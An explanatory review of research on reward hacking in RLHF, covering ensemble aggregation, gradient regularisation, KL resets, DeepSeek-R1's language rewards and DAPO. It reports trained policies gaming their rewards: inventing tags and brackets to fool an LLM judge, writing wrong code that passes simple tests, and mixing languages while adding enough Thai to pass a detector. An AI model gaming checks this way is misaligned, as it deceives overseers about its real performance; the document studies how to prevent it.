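A developer who uses an ensemble of reward models has to combine their scores into one reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a preprint by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), discusses three rules that Coste and colleagues tested in 2024: take the average, take the lowest score, or take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance. According to the preprint, Coste and colleagues found that the more pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues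 (2024) also found ensembles useful, but noted that the members can make the same mistakes.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions of one formula:

effective reward = −β log (average of e^(−r/β))

The average runs over the ensemble's scores r. The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can shift weight towards the lower scores but incurs a penalty of β for each nat of shift. A very large β deters any shift, so the result is the plain average, while a β close to zero lets the adversary put all the weight on the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

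The next table uses an invented ensemble of ten. Eight members give a suspicious answer a score of 3 and two give it −1, so the average is 2.2.

| β | Effective reward from the full formula | Average minus variance / 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −12.02 |

At β = 0.1, the bell-curve version gives −12.02, far below even the harshest member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this weakness but still recommend the bell-curve version as a default, because a small ensemble gives poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

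For simplicity, they also set this β equal to the weight of the KL penalty. With Stiennon and colleagues' weight of 0.05, the rule would subtract ten times the variance, which could easily be too much. Under the preprint's method, developers can choose the two values separately, but then they again have to tune the amount of pessimism.

A Bayesian treatment without the adversary has the opposite effect. It sets the reward to β log (average of e^(r/β)), which at β = 1 would raise the suspicious answer's reward from 2.2 to 2.78. Uncertainty increases the reward because a text that might be excellent counts for more than one that is reliably good. Developers who want protection against reward hacking therefore have to choose a pessimistic method.

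The preprint's contribution is mathematical, and it reports no new training experiments to show that the combined formula works better than the older rules. No formula can help when every ensemble member makes the same mistake. If labellers consistently prefer copied sentences, ten models trained on their choices will probably all give copying high scores, and the variance will be small.

Cohen and colleagues apply pessimism to the original model instead of the score. They propose an imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 30%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and a policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can never take it. If the set includes the true description of human behaviour, a policy's KL divergence from people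 is no larger than its KL divergence from the imitator.

The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system requests help from a person. In theory, these requests become rarer over time. But the imitator is impossible to compute exactly, nobody yet knows how to approximate it well, and the paper does not test it.

### Why flatter solutions might keep the score accurate

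In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to keep the score accurate without tying the policy to the original model. They suggest that hacked rewards tend to be sharp, meaning that a small change can lower the score a lot. For example, a language model acting as a judge might give full marks to a wrong answer with one unusual arrangement of brackets, and much lower marks if the brackets change slightly. A good explanation should keep most of its score when a few words change.

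During training, the gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise the reward fastest, and its norm (length) gives the steepness. Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared norm from the objective:

average proxy reward − γ × (gradient norm)²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favours regions where small changes in the parameters make little difference to the reward. The argument that this keeps the preference model accurate has three steps:

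1. Penalising the gradient norm steers training towards flat maxima, where the reward stays high if the parameters change slightly.
2. At a flat maximum, two similar responses from the policy seldom get very different scores.
3. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, a big difference in their scores must be a mistake. Fewer such differences therefore mean fewer mistakes.

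Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most 0.1, but their proxy scores differ by more than 3. People would be close to evenly split between the two, while the preference model would predict at least a 95% preference for one. If a tenth of the policy's pairs differed this way, the preference model's loss would be at least 0.037 above the best possible. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would have a loss of 0.693.

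This safeguard is unusual because its only outside information is the assumption that true quality changes gradually; it uses no human text or frozen model. The proof also assumes continuous actions with bell-curve noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two answers, since changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and rely on experiments to fill them.

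The calculation takes fairly little compute. The system computes the gradient, takes a tiny step in its direction, computes the gradient again there with the same responses, and uses the difference to estimate how the steepness is changing. In one set of experiments, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

### What resetting the original model does

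The same paper studies reference resets, a simpler change to the KL penalty in which a copy of the current policy replaces the frozen reference model every few hundred steps. *ProRL* (2025) had used resets to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward as training went on.

In theory, resets have the same effect on the best policy as a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies a text's odds by another factor of exp(r/β), so five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same ideal endpoint as one long round at β = 0.06. In the experiment, a run with resets and a run at the equivalent fixed β reached similar proxy scores after 1,200 steps, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score.

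Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to flatness. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the solution and the preference model's loss on the policy's current output all fell. Each new round therefore began where the preference model was more accurate. Gradually lowering β without moving the reference also helped, but less than resets.

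These experiments used Reddit summaries, with a larger preference model as the gold scorer. The table shows how often that scorer rated the policy's summary higher than the reference summary.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
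| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gave large gains for three of the four models and none for the one that was already doing best. They also make the penalty less effective at keeping the policy close to human writing, because after several resets the penalty keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, which may already have drifted.

### Gradient regularisation against the KL penalty

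Ackermann and colleagues then used gradient regularisation without a KL penalty. In one set of experiments, they trained policies to follow general instructions, using a preference model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's choices. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the results. In another set, policies solved school maths problems, and a small language model, given the correct answer, judged each solution. The first three rows give win rates against reference answers, and the last two give accuracy on test problems.

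| Task and size of Qwen 2.5 | Before | No constraint | KL penalty | KL with resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Maths with a judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | not reported | 41.0% |
| Maths with a judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | not reported | 67.8% |

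In the maths experiments, the larger model's accuracy collapsed from 37.5% to 1.9% when it was trained without a constraint. In the smaller model's unconstrained run, the policy produced extra brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge, and the gradient norm rose as this began. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, and gradient regularisation did better still. When a fixed rule, rather than a judge, checked the answers, gradient regularisation beat unconstrained training by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

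On instructions, gradient regularisation has only a small advantage over the KL penalty, except in the largest model. The team repeated the 1.5B experiment three times, retraining the preference model each time, and gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. It also reached its best result sooner. In the repeat with the most accurate preference model, however, resets did best, 42.4% against 40.2%. That fits the idea that gradient regularisation helps most when the score is unreliable.

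Some direct evidence also supports the proposed mechanism. When the team trained a small Qwen model on Reddit summaries with strong gradient regularisation, the preference model became more accurate on the policy's output than at the start. Neither the KL penalty nor resets had this effect.

All these results are the authors' own, and some of the comparisons may favour the new method. For the maths problems, they did not tune the strength of either penalty, and they report trying two learning rates for gradient regularisation but not for the KL penalty. The main comparison also leaves out the Reddit summaries. In single runs on that task with Pythia 1B, gradient regularisation reached at most 58.4%, below the 62.2% the ordinary KL penalty reached in the resets experiment, though the training settings may have differed. The 58.4% score fell to 49.1% when the tiny step changed all the model's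 parameters instead of only its middle layers, so implementation details seem to matter.

The largest open question is whether harmful rewards are usually sharp. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a flat region where the preference model is consistently wrong, and could cause reward hacking there. They did not see this happen and know of no proxy reward with this property. Flattery is a plausible candidate, though, because if labellers reward it, a flattering answer will probably keep its high score when someone rephrases it. Similarly, a high-scoring summary that copies one sentence of the source will probably keep its score if it copies a different one. Gradient regularisation would probably do little to discourage either.

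## Are coherence constraints still needed when answers can be checked?

Developers have less need for a KL penalty when a rule can check the final answer. However, the rule does not keep the model's reasoning readable, so developers who want readable reasoning still have to add a constraint for it. At least one model appears to have learned to get around such a constraint.

### A rule in place of the preference model

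Developers use ensembles, reference resets and gradient regularisation to cope with a score that is sometimes wrong. In mathematics and programming, they can often do without such a score, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the model's code on test cases. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a response 1 point if its final answer is right and −1 otherwise. The team rewrote its problems so that every answer is a whole number, which a program can match reliably. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new version asks for a + b + c.

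Most such projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a simpler relative of PPO. The policy writes several responses to one question, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, and correct responses earn 1 point while wrong ones earn 0, the correct responses have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

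Models trained this way write out a long chain of reasoning before the final answer, but the reward depends only on the answer. A correct response gets the same advantage whether its steps are clear or barely legible. Preference models sometimes gave gibberish a high score, but a correctness rule does not score gibberish in the reasoning, so training neither encourages nor removes it. Models can also game a weak rule. Wen and colleagues found that their models learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests.

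### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained model, without any human-written examples of reasoning. One rule rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded putting the reasoning inside a pair of tags. DeepSeek deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained. It avoided preference models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

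R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to pretraining on text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

R1-Zero was trained with a very weak KL penalty. Its coefficient was 0.001, the same as for Anthropic's early assistants. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the original model served as the reference for only the first 400 of 10,400 steps.

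A stronger KL penalty might not have prevented the language mixing either. As with the empty messages in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, most of the penalty would probably come from the switch to Chinese, because Chinese text is easy to predict once it has begun.

### A reward for staying in one language

For the second model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then added a language-consistency reward:

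language reward = target-language words in the reasoning / all words in the reasoning

If English is the target language and 900 of the 1,000 words in the reasoning are English, the language reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a correct response with half its reasoning in English earns 1.5, while a wrong response with all its reasoning in English earns 1.0, so correctness usually matters more than language.

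The language reward has more influence on questions that the policy always answers correctly. If eight of sixteen responses are 90% English and the other eight are 98% English, their rewards differ by only 0.08. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so their advantages are −1 and +1. A small difference in language can therefore have as much influence on easy questions as correctness has on harder ones.

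DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model's reasoning became steadily less consistent in language as training went on. The reward kept consistency stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because it considered the resulting reasoning more readable and closer to what people prefer.

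This is good evidence that the reward controls language, but weaker evidence that it improves readability. The test measured consistency and benchmark scores, not how well people could follow the reasoning. The formula also ignores word order and meaning, so a chain of thought that just repeated one English word would get the maximum reward.

DeepSeek used a filter as well as the reward. After the first round of reinforcement learning, it sampled many responses, kept the correct ones, and discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It combined the remaining reasoning examples, about 600,000, with about 200,000 others for ordinary next-token training. The filter is harder to exploit than a reward because it selects from responses the model has already written, and the model isn't repeatedly optimized to pass it. In the last round of reinforcement learning,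 DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

### Where DeepSeek still used a preference score

No simple rule can score a poem or a piece of general advice, so DeepSeek trained a preference model for helpfulness. It used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, instead of people to label the training data. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the preference model would not learn to favour longer ones. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs.

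Even so, *DeepSeek-R1* includes a plot in which the helpfulness score rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls. DeepSeek describes this as reward hacking. The result resembles InstructGPT's losses on reading tests, because training on the score damaged an ability that the score didn't measure. The plot doesn't show whether answers to general questions also became worse.

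DeepSeek limited the damage in two ways. It used the preference score only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, which is a form of early stopping. It also applied the helpfulness score only to the summary that follows the reasoning, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. A separate safety model evaluated the whole response.

### Getting past a language detector

A language reward can itself become a target. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained a model called M-Thinker to reason in the language of the question. They considered softer language rewards too weak and designed a strict one, using a free program called langdetect. The total reward worked as follows:

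- A response scored −1 if its format was wrong, or if the detector found anything but the question's language in the reasoning or the answer.
- A response that passed these checks but gave a wrong answer scored 0.
- A correct response that passed scored between 1 and 2, depending on how closely its intermediate results matched those in the model's own English solution to the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 judged the match.

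The training languages were Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Before training, the smaller of the two starting models kept to the question's language in only 6% of its responses across these languages. Zhang and colleagues report nearly 100% for M-Thinker. However, they measured consistency with the same detector they used for the reward, so a model that exploited the detector's errors would also score highly.

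Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* that this happened when they reproduced the method. One response they print answers a Thai question about the chance that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 is a terminating decimal. The reasoning switches between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a line, and is very hard to read. The final answer, 202, is correct, and the detector classified the whole response as Thai with probability 0.9999995.

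They suspect the combination of rewards caused this. The model reasoned better in English and Chinese, and the judge rewarded agreement with an English solution. The policy could earn both rewards by reasoning in its stronger languages and including enough Thai to pass the detector. In the same experiments, a simpler method also used a whole-response detector but no judge, and its policy mostly stayed in the target language.

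The report comes from the paper that introduced PCS, a competing method, and is based on that paper's own runs of M-Thinker on different starting models. It doesn't prove that the original M-Thinker wrote such text. But the mixture in the printed response is clear, and the original training used the same detector.

PCS classifies each line separately. It first requires only 10% of the lines to be in the target language, and raises the requirement in steps to 95% as the policy learns. A policy could still meet this requirement while mixing English into one long line. The longest lines in PCS responses were longer than those from other methods in four of the five languages, but Wang and colleagues examined these lines with DeepSeek-V3 and found mixed languages in fewer than 2% of them.

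### What readable reasoning costs

The same experiments show how much a language reward can reduce accuracy. The table gives results for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on MMATH, a multilingual set of mathematics problems, averaged over the five languages.

| Training | Accuracy, 4B | Lines in the question's language, 4B | Accuracy, 8B | Lines in the question's language, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
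| Correctness only | 32.9% | 1.0% | 40.0% | 7.3% |
| Correctness plus a simple language reward | 26.8% | 93.3% | 31.8% | 98.2% |
| M-Thinker, as reproduced | 35.2% | 86.4% | 38.8% | 93.6% |
| PCS | 33.0% | 97.5% | 38.3% | 97.6% |

Models rewarded only for correctness reasoned almost entirely in languages other than the target language, mostly English. The simple language reward reversed this but lowered accuracy by 6 points in the smaller model and 8 in the larger. PCS caused no such loss in the smaller model and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in the larger. Part of its advantage may come from its different starting examples, which were English solutions with 30% of their lines translated into the target language.

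M-Thinker's good result here depends on how strictly one defines language consistency. When a response had to be correct and have at least 80% of its lines in the right language, M-Thinker scored 38.2% and PCS 37.9%. With a 95% threshold, M-Thinker fell to 22.9% and PCS only to 34.3%.

How quickly the policy switches languages also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues tried a version of PCS that directly rewarded the share of lines in the target language, without gradually raising a threshold. The policy switched sooner, but it was less accurate than with ordinary PCS throughout training.

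DeepSeek's own language reward reduced performance much less. One likely reason is that its mathematics examples were mainly in English and Chinese, the languages in which its models already reasoned best. Restricting a model to one language hurts its performance less when it already reasons well in that language.

A more general objection is that rewarding how reasoning looks may make it less informative about how the model actually reached its answer.

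### Why some recipes drop the KL penalty

DAPO removes the KL penalty. It argues that ordinary preference training is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, but a model learning long reasoning has to move far from it, so the penalty would hold back the change developers want. DAPO also uses a correctness rule instead of a preference model, so it has less reason to keep the policy near text that a preference model can score reliably.

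DAPO's results show that training can succeed without the KL penalty. Starting from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, DAPO reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's method on the same model, and needed half as many training steps. But the team's breakdown of the gains starts from plain GRPO at 30% and adds five other changes one at a time, so it does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

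Several of those changes address degenerate text. Even though a rule checked every answer, very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. Plain GRPO gives each response equal weight, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the influence of a token in a 1,000-token response. As a result, training did little to discourage the gibberish. DAPO gives every token equal weight instead. This raised accuracy by only one point, but the team found it made training more stable.

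DAPO also penalises length directly. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to one point at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Like the rules against repetition in early summarisers, this penalty targets one visible fault.

Some groups of responses also became nearly identical. This stops learning, because if every response to a question earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. A KL penalty would preserve some variety, but *DAPO* instead loosens the PPO-style limit on each update. With the usual limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update. DAPO allows 1.28%, so rare tokens can gain probability faster.

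Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, make a more limited proposal than their title suggests. They keep the penalty but weaken it wherever the original model is unsure which token comes next. They multiply each token's penalty by

((H_max − H) / H_max)^k

H is the entropy of the original model's prediction, H_max is its highest possible value, and k sets how strongly uncertainty reduces the penalty. Suppose there are two possible tokens and k is 1. If the original model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, the penalty keeps 92% of its strength. At 90% and 10% it keeps 53%, and at an even split it disappears.

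The experiment used an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning to add eight-digit numbers. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to handle the extra digit, and the original model's predictions were much less certain there than elsewhere. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the probability of getting these tokens right often fell back towards its starting value. It rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, and the model solved significantly more problems.

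This weighting might preserve a model's grammar while letting its reasoning change, since a language model is usually confident about routine grammar. Vassoyan and colleagues did not test that, because their model only did sums. They acknowledge that the weighting doesn't help when the original model is confidently wrong, because the penalty then stays close to full strength.

### What recent projects use

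Later practice varies. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long responses, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that the best penalty strength depends on the subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

Several specialised projects from 2026 also use little or no KL penalty, for different reasons. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns it off so that only the reward shapes the policy. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a science and mathematics model, does the same because the team's two graphics processors did not have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model. *Euston* (2026) rewards an 8-billion-parameter model for correct true-or-false verdicts and sets the KL coefficient at 0.001. It warns that with such a low value, it is essential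 to test whether the model has kept its general abilities.

Some projects still use a KL penalty to keep the model's language from getting worse. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, uses one to prevent worse language, changes in format and "exploitative outputs". Most of these projects are small, so they are weak evidence of how the largest developers train their models.

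Experiments that remove the KL penalty show that it can also keep training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty made more and more errors when the reward came only at the end of a task. But those models learned from scratch, so there was no original language model for the penalty to keep them close to. It instead compared each model with the recent copy of itself that had written the responses.

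Wang and colleagues' evidence is closer to ordinary practice. PCS uses a KL coefficient of 0.001 and resets the reference model whenever the measured divergence exceeds 0.2. Performance dropped substantially when they removed both the penalty and the resets. Because they removed them together, we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.
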